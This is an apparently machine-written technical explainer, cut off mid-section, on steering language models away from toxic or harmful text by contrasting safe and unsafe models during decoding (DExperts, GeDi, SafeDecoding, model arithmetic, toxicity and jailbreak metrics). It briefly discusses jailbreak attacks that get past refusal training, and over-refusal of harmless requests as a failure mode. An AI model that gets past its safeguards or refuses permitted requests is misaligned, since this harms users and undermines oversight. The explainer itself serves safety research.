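# Steering a language model away from unsafe text by contrasting a safe and an unsafe model

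## What does it mean to steer a model with a safe and an unsafe model?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. Steering with a safe and an unsafe model means changing these probabilities in the target model, the one whose output people will read, before it picks a token. Two other models process the same text. The safe model favours acceptable text, and the unsafe model favours text that the developers want to avoid. The method raises a token's probability in the target model if the safe model gives that token a higher probability than the unsafe model does, and lowers it if the safe model gives it a lower one. The target model's parameters do not change.

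Papers often call the safe model the expert and the unsafe one the anti-expert. Methods use two models instead of one because subtraction removes what they have in common. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model trained on film reviews. On its own, the model pushes any text towards words like "cinematic", whether it is imitating kind or harsh reviews, so this effect disappears when the method contrasts the two sets of predictions. Grammar and subject matter should cancel in much the same way, leaving mostly the difference in acceptability. To save resources, some methods use an ordinary model without safety training, or even the target model itself, as the unsafe one.

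### How a language model picks the next token

The model first computes a raw score for each token, the logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's exponential by 2.72 before normalization, which is why logits are a convenient place to steer.

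A decoding method must still choose each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to show that neither extreme suits open-ended writing. Searching for the most probable continuation produced text that repeated itself in loops. Sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text, which they blamed on the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together probable enough that sampling soon picks a bad one.

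The usual remedy is to drop the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a total of p. In the toy example, a p of 0.9 keeps the first two tokens (0.67 + 0.24 = 0.91) and rescales them to 0.73 and 0.27. Unlike top-k, top-p keeps more tokens when many continuations are plausible and fewer when only one or two are. Sampling can also use a temperature, a constant that divides all logits before the softmax. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the most likely tokens.

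A safe model may give a high probability to a token that makes no sense in context. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) therefore first truncates the target model's list of candidate tokens, then steers only among those that remain.

### Where a developer can intervene

Decoding, the process of picking tokens, is one of four points at which a developer can try to make a model's text safer. Before decoding, the developer can clean the training data or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of good behaviour. After decoding, the developer can filter the finished text, checking it with a classifier and blocking it if it fails, or re-rank, generating several complete answers and keeping the one that a scorer rates best.

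The methods described here act during decoding. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, classes DExperts as "contrastive decoding". It distinguishes decoding methods from two other ways of influencing a model without retraining it: rewriting the prompt and altering the model's internal activations. The methods described here are practical because a developer can use them to steer a model too large to retrain, sometimes without access to its parameters, and can change the steering strength from one request to the next.

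A safe and an unsafe model can also be used earlier, during training. In *Learn What NOT to Learn*, Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023) fine-tune a chatbot with an objective that pulls its predictions towards a safe model's and pushes them away from a toxic model's. Neither model is needed once training ends. They object that in decoding-time methods, the extra models take up memory or slow down every reply for as long as the system is in use. The objection is fair, and anyone who steers during decoding has to show that the flexibility justifies the extra memory or slower replies.

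### Two problems, a few years apart

Around 2020, the worry was toxic text, meaning rude, hateful or abusive content. Models at the time had no safety training and continued whatever text they received, in the style of the web pages and books they had learned from. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five models, including GPT-2 and the original GPT-3, harmless half-sentences as prompts and sampled 25 continuations of each. For roughly half of the prompts, at least one continuation was toxic.

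By 2024 the models in wide use were chat models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests, and concern had shifted to adversarial prompts (often called jailbreaks) that get past this training. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined the token probabilities of chat models under several such attacks. Even when an attack worked, the opening words of a refusal were still among the more likely tokens, though less likely than the opening words of a compliant answer. A modest shift in probabilities might therefore be enough to make the model refuse.

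Avoiding toxic text and refusing harmful requests are quite different tasks. Toxicity can enter a text at any word, and a model steered away from it still continues the text. The safe response to a harmful request is usually a refusal, which tends to come in the first few words or not at all. If the model also refuses harmless requests, it has become safer only by becoming less useful.

### How researchers measure toxic text

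Most of the toxicity experiments share one test set, which Gehman and colleagues released under the same name as their paper. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt. The model writes up to 20 tokens, 25 times over, and two numbers summarise the result:

- **Maximum toxicity** is the score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.
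- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or more.

Both measures describe something close to a worst case, and both rise with the number of continuations sampled. GPT-2's toxicity probability on harmless prompts was 0.48. If every prompt carried the same risk, a chance of about 2.6 per cent per continuation would be enough to produce that figure. In the 2020 tests, further training on non-toxic text lowered the probability to 0.23, while blocking a list of offensive words lowered it only to 0.43. PPLM, an early decoding-time method that adjusts a model's internal state with the help of a toxicity classifier, reached 0.17. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. The smaller sample makes PPLM look better in the comparison.

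The toxicity scores come from Perspective API, a free online classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores a short text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" of the kind that makes people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues read the score as a probability. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a half-toxic set of texts, unlike any real body of text, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to no particular severity or frequency of harm. There is also some evidence that the tool works less well on machine-written text. Gehman and colleagues found that its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with their own judgments on web documents, but 0.65 on GPT-2's output.

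A worse problem with old results is that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the prompts of RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Scores from different years are therefore not on the same scale, and only comparisons within one paper are reasonably safe. Soon nobody will be able to repeat the measurements, because the service will close after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement.

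A model could avoid toxicity by writing nonsense, so experiments also report perplexity, a rough measure of fluency. A reference model reads the text, and the formula is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $x_1 \dots x_T$ are the tokens of the text and $P$ is the reference model's probability. A perplexity of 30 means that the reference model was on average as uncertain as in a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. Liu and colleagues use GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of the model they steer. Lower usually means more fluent, but only up to a point: the looping text that Holtzman and colleagues describe has very low perplexity, lower than human writing.

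### How researchers measure harmful answers

For chat models the main metric is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Measuring it requires a way to decide what counts as an answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, count a response as a successful attack if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, have another language model grade each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

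The method used to judge whether an attack succeeded can decide the result. For one category of attack, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured a success rate of 96.0 per cent by keyword matching and 2.7 per cent with a model as judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing, with the same definition of success and the same rules for repeated tries, and if the judge measures it accurately. Many published comparisons don't meet both conditions.

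Keyword matching seems especially poorly suited to evaluating steering. These methods work largely by making refusal phrases more likely at the start of a response, and keyword matching checks for the same phrases. A response that opened with an apology and then complied would be marked safe, while a garbled response without an apology would count as a successful attack even if it helped nobody.

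Over-refusal tests such as XSTest and FalseReject check for the opposite failure, using harmless requests that look sensitive. The false refusal rate is the share of these requests that the model refuses. A low attack success rate means little without the false refusal rate, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Researchers usually also test general usefulness, for example with school mathematics problems.

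### How far apart are two models?

Several of the newer methods need a single number for how strongly the safe and unsafe models disagree about the next token. Such a number is a divergence. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens it is

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In words: for each token, take the logarithm of its probability under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$, then average these logarithms, weighting each token by its probability under $P$. If $P$ is the safe model and $Q$ the unsafe one, this is the average log-ratio between them. The simpler alternative is the sum of absolute differences,

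$$\sum_{x} |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

which subtracts one probability from the other for each token, ignores the sign and adds up the results. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no token in common. Half of it is the amount of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose the safe model gives "Sorry", "Sure" and "The" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the unsafe model gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The sum of absolute differences is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.78 from safe to unsafe but 0.61 in the other direction, so the order matters. It also becomes infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to a token that is possible under the first. Khalatbari and colleagues avoid both problems with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which takes the KL divergence from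 each distribution to the average of the two, then averages the results. None of these measures shows why two models diverge, which may be because a request is dangerous or because one model is smaller and writes worse.

### A short history

This approach began in 2020 with GeDi, in which Krause and colleagues steered GPT-2 with one small model that predicted the next token under a desired and an undesired label. In 2021, DExperts replaced the labels with two separately fine-tuned models and added the difference between their logits to those of the target model. In 2024, SafeDecoding used the idea to defend chat models against attacks, by contrasting a model with a safety-tuned copy of itself over the first few tokens of a reply.

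Since 2025, researchers have also used the disagreement between models for gating, which means deciding when to steer and how hard. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, switch between a helpful and a cautious mode according to how often a small safe model's tokens pass a check against the combined prediction. SecDecoding, from November 2025, scales the steering strength with the divergence between two small models. In January 2026, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, let the safe model take over completely at any token where the two distributions differ too much. A month later, Shen and colleagues added up the disagreement across tokens and steered only when the running total crossed a threshold.

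## How does the difference between two models change the next word?

Most methods of this kind rest on one formula, which Liu and colleagues set out for DExperts. Write $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ for a token's logits under the target, safe and unsafe models. The steered logit is

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)$$

and the softmax turns the steered logits into probabilities as usual. The steering strength $\alpha$ sets how far the pair can move the target model. At 0 it has no effect. The subtraction works only if all three models split text into the same tokens.

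The formula is easier to understand in terms of probabilities. A logit is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. So $z^+ - z^-$ equals the log-ratio, $\log(P^+/P^-)$, plus another such constant, and the softmax ignores constants. Taking exponentials gives

$$\tilde P(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(v)\left(\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $P$, $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities under the target, safe and unsafe models, and $Z$ is whatever number makes the results add up to 1.

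Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". A toxic model tends to predict "her" as the next word, which makes a violent sentence likely. The numbers below are invented and assume a vocabulary of three tokens.

| | "her" | "his" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Safe model | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Unsafe model | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
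| Safe divided by unsafe | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Log-ratio | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Steered, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Steered, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

For $\alpha = 1$, multiplying each target probability by its ratio gives 0.25, 0.6 and 0.3. These add up to 1.15, so dividing each by 1.15 gives the steered probabilities. For $\alpha = 2$, the ratios are squared first.

Steering makes "her" less likely even though the safe model gives it a probability of 0.3, the same as "the", because the unsafe model gives it twice that probability. The target model's own probabilities still matter, so "her" remains the most likely word when $\alpha$ is below about 0.37. As $\alpha$ grows, the token with the highest ratio of safe to unsafe probability eventually takes all the probability, even if it is unlikely under the target model. This is why "the" gains probability at first and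 then starts to lose it to "his".

### Two things called divergence

Each token has its own signed log-ratio, which changes the probabilities. The KL divergence from the safe to the unsafe model averages these log-ratios into a single number, 0.3 × (−0.69) + 0.4 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.41, or about 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Papers use "divergence" for both the log-ratios and the KL divergence, but the KL divergence is a single number that doesn't show which words the safe model rates higher than the unsafe one. If the two models each swapped their probabilities for "her" and "his", the KL divergence would still be 0.19, but steering at $\alpha = 1$ would now raise "her" from 0.5 to 0.69. A method can therefore use the KL divergence, or another score of agreement, to decide whether to steer, as Fang and colleagues do when they choose between blending two models and letting the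 safe one take over. To choose which words to favour, it needs the log-ratios or the safe model's own probabilities.

The average can also hide extreme values. A token with near-zero probability under both models adds almost nothing to the KL divergence, but its log-ratio may be the largest in the vocabulary.

### Why the candidate list is cut first

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) compares a large model with a small one from the same family to improve writing quality, not safety. It chooses words to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one does. In one example, the absurd token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in a hundred trillion under the small one. Both probabilities are negligible, but because the first is close to 40,000 times the second, "NetMessage" scored far above the correct continuation,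 "1961".

Multiplying by the target model's probability gives some protection against very unlikely tokens, but not enough at high steering strengths. Suppose the example above had a fourth token with a target probability of 3 in a billion and a safe-to-unsafe ratio of 40,000. At $\alpha = 1$, its final probability would be about 1 in 10,000. At $\alpha = 2$, the strength that Liu and colleagues used against toxicity, the squared ratio is 1.6 billion, and the token's final probability would be roughly 70 per cent.

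This is why DExperts cuts the target model's list of candidate tokens, with top-k or top-p, before it steers. Every token outside the list gets a logit of minus infinity, which no finite adjustment can undo. The method then samples from the steered distribution without cutting it again. With a top-p of 0.8, the example keeps only "her" and "his", and steering at $\alpha = 1$ gives them probabilities of 0.29 and 0.71. The method can no longer choose "the", even though the safe model favors it. If every token on the list leads to unsafe text, steering can only choose the least unsafe of them.

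Li and colleagues use a different cut-off, keeping only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the most likely one. This also helps when both models give the right token a high probability. After "unic", both of their models gave the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so the contrast between them was nearly zero and worse endings scored higher. In such cases the cut-off leaves only one candidate, so the contrast doesn't affect the choice.

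A gentler option is to keep unlikely tokens but set their ratio to 1, so that steering cannot promote them. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, using the same arithmetic at a strength of 1. Factual errors per prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.289 at a top-p of 0.95 but rose to 0.352 at 0.9. The benefit is small and inconsistent, although extreme ratios should matter more at higher strengths.

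### Steering with only an unsafe model

A developer without a safe model can let the target model take its place. Replacing $z^+$ with $z$ in the DExperts formula gives

$$z' = (1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\,z^-$$

In probabilities, this is $P^{1+\alpha}/(P^-)^{\alpha}$ before normalisation. In the example, the three words get 0.39, 0.42 and 0.19 at $\alpha = 1$, and 0.28, 0.55 and 0.16 at $\alpha = 2$. The effect is weaker than with the full pair because the target model also gives "her" a high probability. The ratio for that word is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 when the safe model is used.

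In the unsafe-only version, the exponent $1+\alpha$ also tends to concentrate probability on words that were already likely. If the unsafe model gave every token the same probability, the formula would be equivalent to sampling the target model at a temperature of $1/(1+\alpha)$, which is one third at $\alpha = 2$. Liu and colleagues found that this version produced less fluent and less varied text. They attributed this to a less effective contrast, but the lower effective temperature may be part of the reason.

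Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDETOX*, use the same contrast to write training text. They score a text $x$ by $\log P_{\text{base}}(x) - \log P_{\text{toxic}}(x)$, where the toxic model is a further-trained copy of the base model, and they train other models on text sampled according to this score. Their justification also helps to explain what a log-ratio measures. If the parameters of the two models, $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{toxic}}$, are close together, then

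$$\log P_{\text{base}}(x) - \log P_{\text{toxic}}(x) \approx (\theta_{\text{base}} - \theta_{\text{toxic}})^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \log P_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on $x$ would move the base model's parameters. The text $x$ scores highly if training on it would move the model away from its toxic copy.

### GeDi: two sets of predictions as a classifier

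GeDi, the older method, reaches a similar result by way of classification. Write $c$ for the desired label and $\bar c$ for the undesired one. Krause and colleagues use Bayes' rule to turn their small model's predictions under each label into the probability that a text belongs to the desired class:

$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c)}{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c) + P(\bar c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid \bar c)}$$

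GeDi multiplies the target model's probability for each candidate token by $P(c \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$, where $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far followed by that token, and then renormalises. The exponent $\omega$ acts as the steering strength.

GeDi is faster than an ordinary classifier because its small model predicts all the candidate tokens at once, so each step needs only two passes, one for each label. The classifier would have to assess each candidate separately, which means 20,000 or more evaluations per step for a typical vocabulary.

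To compare GeDi with DExperts, let $O$ be the odds that the text so far belongs to the desired class, and $r$ the candidate token's probability under the desired label divided by its probability under the undesired one. Bayes' rule then reduces to

$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{O\,r}{1 + O\,r}$$

With even odds and the ratios from the example, the chances that "her", "his" and "the" belong to the desired class are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.60. At $\omega = 1$ the steered probabilities are 0.34, 0.41 and 0.25, a smaller shift than DExperts produces at $\alpha = 1$.

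Because a classifier's probability cannot exceed 1, an extreme ratio of 40,000 has hardly more effect than a ratio of 100. If the earlier text already looks safe, $O$ is large, nearly every token scores close to 1, and steering has little effect. If it looks unsafe, $O$ is small and the expression is close to $O\,r$. $O$ then cancels when the probabilities are normalised, and GeDi behaves like DExperts with $\omega$ in place of $\alpha$. In practice, Krause and colleagues reduce the influence of earlier text by raising the text's probability under each label to a power equal to a learned parameter divided by the number of tokens. This worked better for texts of varying length, but it also reduces the effect of each new token as the text grows.

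GeDi also shortens the candidate list, but by a different standard from DExperts. It removes the tokens least likely to belong to the desired class, while keeping enough tokens to hold a minimum share of the steered probability.

### Model arithmetic

*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) gives the common form of these formulas, a weighted sum of the logarithms of the models' probabilities. In DExperts, the target model has weight 1, the safe model $\alpha$ and the unsafe model $-\alpha$. The sum can also include a classifier, so GeDi fits this form too.

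Dekoninck and colleagues prove that such a sum solves an optimisation problem. Given models $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$ with weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, the distribution $\tilde P$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, D_{KL}(\tilde P \parallel Q_i)$$

is the softmax of $\sum_i \lambda_i \log Q_i$ divided by $\sum_i \lambda_i$. For DExperts, this means that the steered distribution stays as close as possible to the target and safe models while moving away from the unsafe one, in proportion to the weights.

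The weights must add up to a positive number. If the sum is negative, the problem turns into maximising a divergence, which has no useful answer. DExperts always satisfies the condition, since $1 + \alpha - \alpha = 1$. Because the weights are divided by their sum, some formulas are stronger than they look. Dekoninck and colleagues test the target model minus 0.6 times a copy of itself prompted to be toxic. Dividing these weights by their sum, 0.4, gives 2.5 and −1.5, which is the unsafe-only formula with $\alpha = 1.5$. A weight of −0.96 on the toxic copy would correspond to $\alpha = 24$.

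Subtracting a whole model changes the balance between words that nobody objects to. In the unsafe-only example at $\alpha = 1$, "the" falls from 0.2 to 0.19 even though the target and unsafe models give it the same probability. Dekoninck and colleagues avoid this with what they call a union, which takes the higher of two models' probabilities for each token. Subtracting the union of the target and unsafe models penalises only the tokens to which the unsafe model gives a higher probability than the target model does. With a weight of −0.5, equivalent to $\alpha = 1$, "her" falls to 0.45, while "his" and "the" come out at 0.33 and 0.22, keeping their original ratio of three to two. The penalty on "her" is the same as before, but "his" no longer gets a bonus, so the total shift is smaller and the method can use a much larger weight.

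There is some evidence that the weights give gradual control over the text. Dekoninck and colleagues varied one weight at a time on 1,000 everyday instructions and used classifiers to measure traits such as formality and simplicity. Most traits increased smoothly and roughly linearly with the relative weight.

### The log-ratio as a reward

Developers often fine-tune chat models with reinforcement learning. The model earns a reward $r$ for good answers and pays a penalty for drifting away from its starting point, which prevents it from chasing the reward at the expense of everything else. For the choice of a single token, the aim is to find the distribution $\tilde P$ that maximises

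$$\sum_v \tilde P(v)\, r(v) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\tilde P \parallel P)$$

where $P$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is $\tilde P(v) = \frac{1}{Z} P(v)\, e^{r(v)/\beta}$. If the reward is the log-ratio $\log(P^+/P^-)$ and $\beta$ is $1/\alpha$, this is exactly the DExperts formula.

In the example, the target model's average reward is −0.06. Steering at $\alpha = 1$ raises it to 0.32, with a KL divergence of 0.18 from the target model. Increasing $\alpha$ to 2 adds less reward and more divergence than the first step did, bringing them to 0.52 and 0.47. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) describes the same trade-off in trained models, which barely change when $\beta$ is too large but overfit the reward and lose coherence when it is too small.

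The log-ratio can be treated as an actual reward because, as Mitchell and colleagues explain, any fine-tuned model is the best possible solution for some reward, namely $\beta$ times the log-ratio between that model and the one it started from. If a developer makes the safe model by fine-tuning the unsafe one, the log-ratio measures what the safety training in effect rewarded. Mitchell and colleagues use this to transfer fine-tuning between model sizes, adding the difference between the chat and untuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to a 70-billion-parameter version with no chat training. In DExperts, both models come from the same kind of general-purpose model, so the log-ratio is the difference between two such rewards, one for imitating acceptable comments and one for imitating toxic ones.

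Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared log-ratios used as rewards with ordinary reward models, which have an extra output trained to score answers. They trained both kinds on the same data, using six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and tested which of two answers each scored higher. The log-ratios did worse on answers similar to the training data, and also when the answers were paraphrased or translated. They did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Razin and colleagues argue, with proofs for simplified cases, that log-ratios depend more on the particular tokens in an answer and less on its meaning. Raising the reward of one answer can lower that of another with the same meaning. This suggests that steering with a pair of models may avoid certain words but miss the same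 idea in different words, although the experiments tested only the ranking of whole answers, not steering.

Another of their results is more encouraging. They trained a model with a billion parameters to recognise routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. The model's log-ratio identified the correct route in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, yet the model could not produce a single correct route itself. The task is artificial, but it shows that a model can accurately judge text that it could not write. Steering a large model with a small pair requires this ability.

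### Why steering words is not the same as steering sentences

The reward argument is exact for one token. For a whole text, the corresponding solution multiplies the probability of each complete text by its ratio, then normalises once over all possible texts. No computer can add up all possible texts, so these methods normalise at every token instead. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, and its results can differ considerably from those of the exact solution.

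Suppose the target model starts a reply with "You" or "That", with equal probability. The safe and unsafe models have the same probabilities as each other for this first word and for everything that follows "That". After "You", the next word is either an insult or a harmless word. The target model gives the insult a probability of 0.95, the safe model 0.2, and the unsafe model 0.8. Without steering, 47.5 per cent of replies contain the insult.

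Token-by-token steering at $\alpha = 1$ does not change the probabilities for the first word, because the ratio between the two models is 1 there. After "You", it cuts the probability of the insult from 0.95 to 0.54, so 27 per cent of all replies contain the insult. Reweighting complete replies lowers that share to 17 per cent because it also makes "You" less common, from 50 per cent to 30, as most replies that start with "You" contain the insult. Token-by-token steering can make a dangerous opening less likely only when the two models give that opening different probabilities.

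In general, the token-by-token method gives a text the probability

$$\prod_{t} \frac{1}{Z_t}\,P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P^+(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $Z_t$ depends on that text. Whole-text reweighting has the same product with a single constant in place of all the $Z_t$. The two agree only if the $Z_t$ multiply to the same number for every possible text. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) has a short proof of this for temperature, and the algebra carries over. There is one convenient exception. If the target model is also the unsafe model and $\alpha$ is 1, the two cancel, every $Z_t$ is 1, and the formula returns the safe model itself.

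The unsafe-only formula acts partly like a low temperature, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows that this kind of sharpening favours words with many mediocre continuations, whereas sharpening whole texts favours words with a few very likely ones.

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use real probabilities to show that combining predictions token by token differs from combining the probabilities of complete answers. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of predictions to find physicists who were also authors. Compared with multiplying the probabilities of complete answers, the token-by-token product gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because bland words such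 as "a" are likely after either prompt. They then asked the model directly for a favourite "physicist and author". Its probabilities had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-answer scores and 0.090 with the token-by-token scores. This is one toy experiment with an old model, and it involves no subtraction, but the mechanism is the same.

To correct the error, a method has to consider how the text will continue. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) derives the best next-token distribution from a value function, which estimates the reward that the finished text will earn. In the example with the insult, this estimate would make "You" less likely from the start, whereas the log-ratio covers only the current token. Looking ahead takes a lot of computation, however. *GenARM* (2024) explains that reward models trained on complete answers score half-finished ones inaccurately, and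 that completing an answer for each candidate token is slow. Chan and colleagues instead write many drafts in parallel, repeatedly dropping those that score badly and copying those that score well. With enough drafts, this comes as close as desired to whole-text reweighting, but the models have to process every draft. A log-ratio takes only one pass through each of the two extra models per token, which is the main reason to use it even though it doesn't look ahead.

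## Where do the safe and unsafe models come from?

The log-ratio reflects every difference between the safe and unsafe models, including those unrelated to safety, so what it measures depends on how developers made the two models.

### Fine-tuning on labelled comments

For DExperts, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on online comments from a public Jigsaw data set, in which several people had judged each comment. They trained the unsafe model on the 159,782 comments that at least half of the annotators called toxic, and the safe model on the 1,401,762 that no annotator called toxic. Training the largest pair, with 774 million parameters in each model, took about 16 hours on one graphics processor.

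Both training sets come from the same source so that the style of a comment section cancels out in the subtraction. On its own, the safe model is only slightly less toxic than plain GPT-2. When Liu and colleagues generated text with it alone, the toxicity probability was 0.46, against 0.52 for GPT-2, and the perplexity was 41 instead of 25.

An experiment with film reviews shows the cancellation more clearly. Liu and colleagues trained one model on positive reviews and one on negative reviews, with fewer than 5,000 reviews each, and used them to steer GPT-2 towards positive text. On neutral prompts, the positive model alone wrote positive continuations 80 per cent of the time, but, like GeDi's review model, it tended to bring every subject back to films, and its perplexity was 64. Using both models to steer GPT-2 raised the share of positive continuations to 94 per cent and lowered the perplexity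 to 46. Subtracting only the negative model, at a lower steering strength, gave 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for unsteered GPT-2, so steering away from negative text is evidently a weak way to get positive text.

A developer who wants to block some other kind of text may not have 160,000 examples of it, so Liu and colleagues trained pairs of models on five amounts of data, from 40,960 to 10.24 million tokens per model. The smallest amount is about 650 comments, less than 0.4 per cent of the toxic set, and training on it takes about three minutes. The resulting pair still reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level, though more data helped further. The non-toxic model had equally little data, so the result doesn't depend on a large supply of non-toxic text.

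The contrast captures what annotators recognise as toxic in short comments. It probably does little to prevent a polite, well-written answer to a dangerous request, because few such texts would appear in either set.

### Letting the target model write the toxic examples

Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, trained an unsafe model without labelled comments. They gave GPT-2 Large the 5,000 most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and collected its continuations under many sampling settings. Then they fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on the resulting 130,000 documents. They didn't sort the documents by toxicity because the prompts alone made the text toxic enough. The small model's continuations of harmless story prompts had an average toxicity of 0.59.

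They call the method self-detoxification. Their formula includes a weight for the target model's logits, but they set it to zero to get the most control. The target model chooses the k most likely tokens, and within that list the steered probability is

$$\tilde P(v) \propto \frac{1}{P^-(v)}$$

In the example from the previous section, where the unsafe model gives "her", "his" and "the" probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the steered probabilities are 0.14, 0.43 and 0.43. The target model gave "his" a higher probability than "the", but this difference no longer affects the result. The cut-off is essential here because without it, the formula would favour the words that are least likely under the unsafe model.

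With k set to 10, average toxicity fell from 0.49 to 0.26 on toxic prompts and from 0.22 to 0.14 on story prompts. The 0.14 is close to the 0.13 that Xu and colleagues measured in GPT-2's training data. The effect on writing quality is less clear. They measured quality by the share of distinct words and word pairs, which rose from 54 to 83 per cent on story prompts. They took this rise as a good sign, but randomly chosen words would also score well, and they report neither perplexity nor human ratings for the steered text.

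Because the target model wrote the training text, the unsafe model learns the kinds of toxicity that the target model produces, but it can miss kinds that the prompts didn't bring out. It also learns words that merely tend to occur in toxic text. Xu and colleagues found that steering cut the rate at which the output mentioned minority groups by about half, from 0.030 to 0.014 per cent of story continuations and from 0.151 to 0.082 per cent on toxic prompts. PPLM, the older classifier-based method, cut this rate further but removed much less toxicity.

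### A learned prefix on a shared model

The target model can also act as the unsafe model when a trained prefix is added to its prompt. *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes DetoxiGen, which leaves the target model's parameters frozen and trains only a prefix of 100 "virtual tokens". These are vectors that take the place of words at the start of the prompt, and training can set them to values that match no real word. DetoxiGen trains the prefix on the same 160,000 or so toxic comments that DExperts uses, without the non-toxic ones. For GPT-2 Large, the prefix consists of 128,000 numbers, about one for every 6,000 parameters in the model, which saves most of the memory that a second model would need.

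DetoxiGen subtracts probabilities instead of logits:

$$\tilde P(v) \propto P(v) + \alpha\,\bigl(P(v) - P^-(v)\bigr)$$

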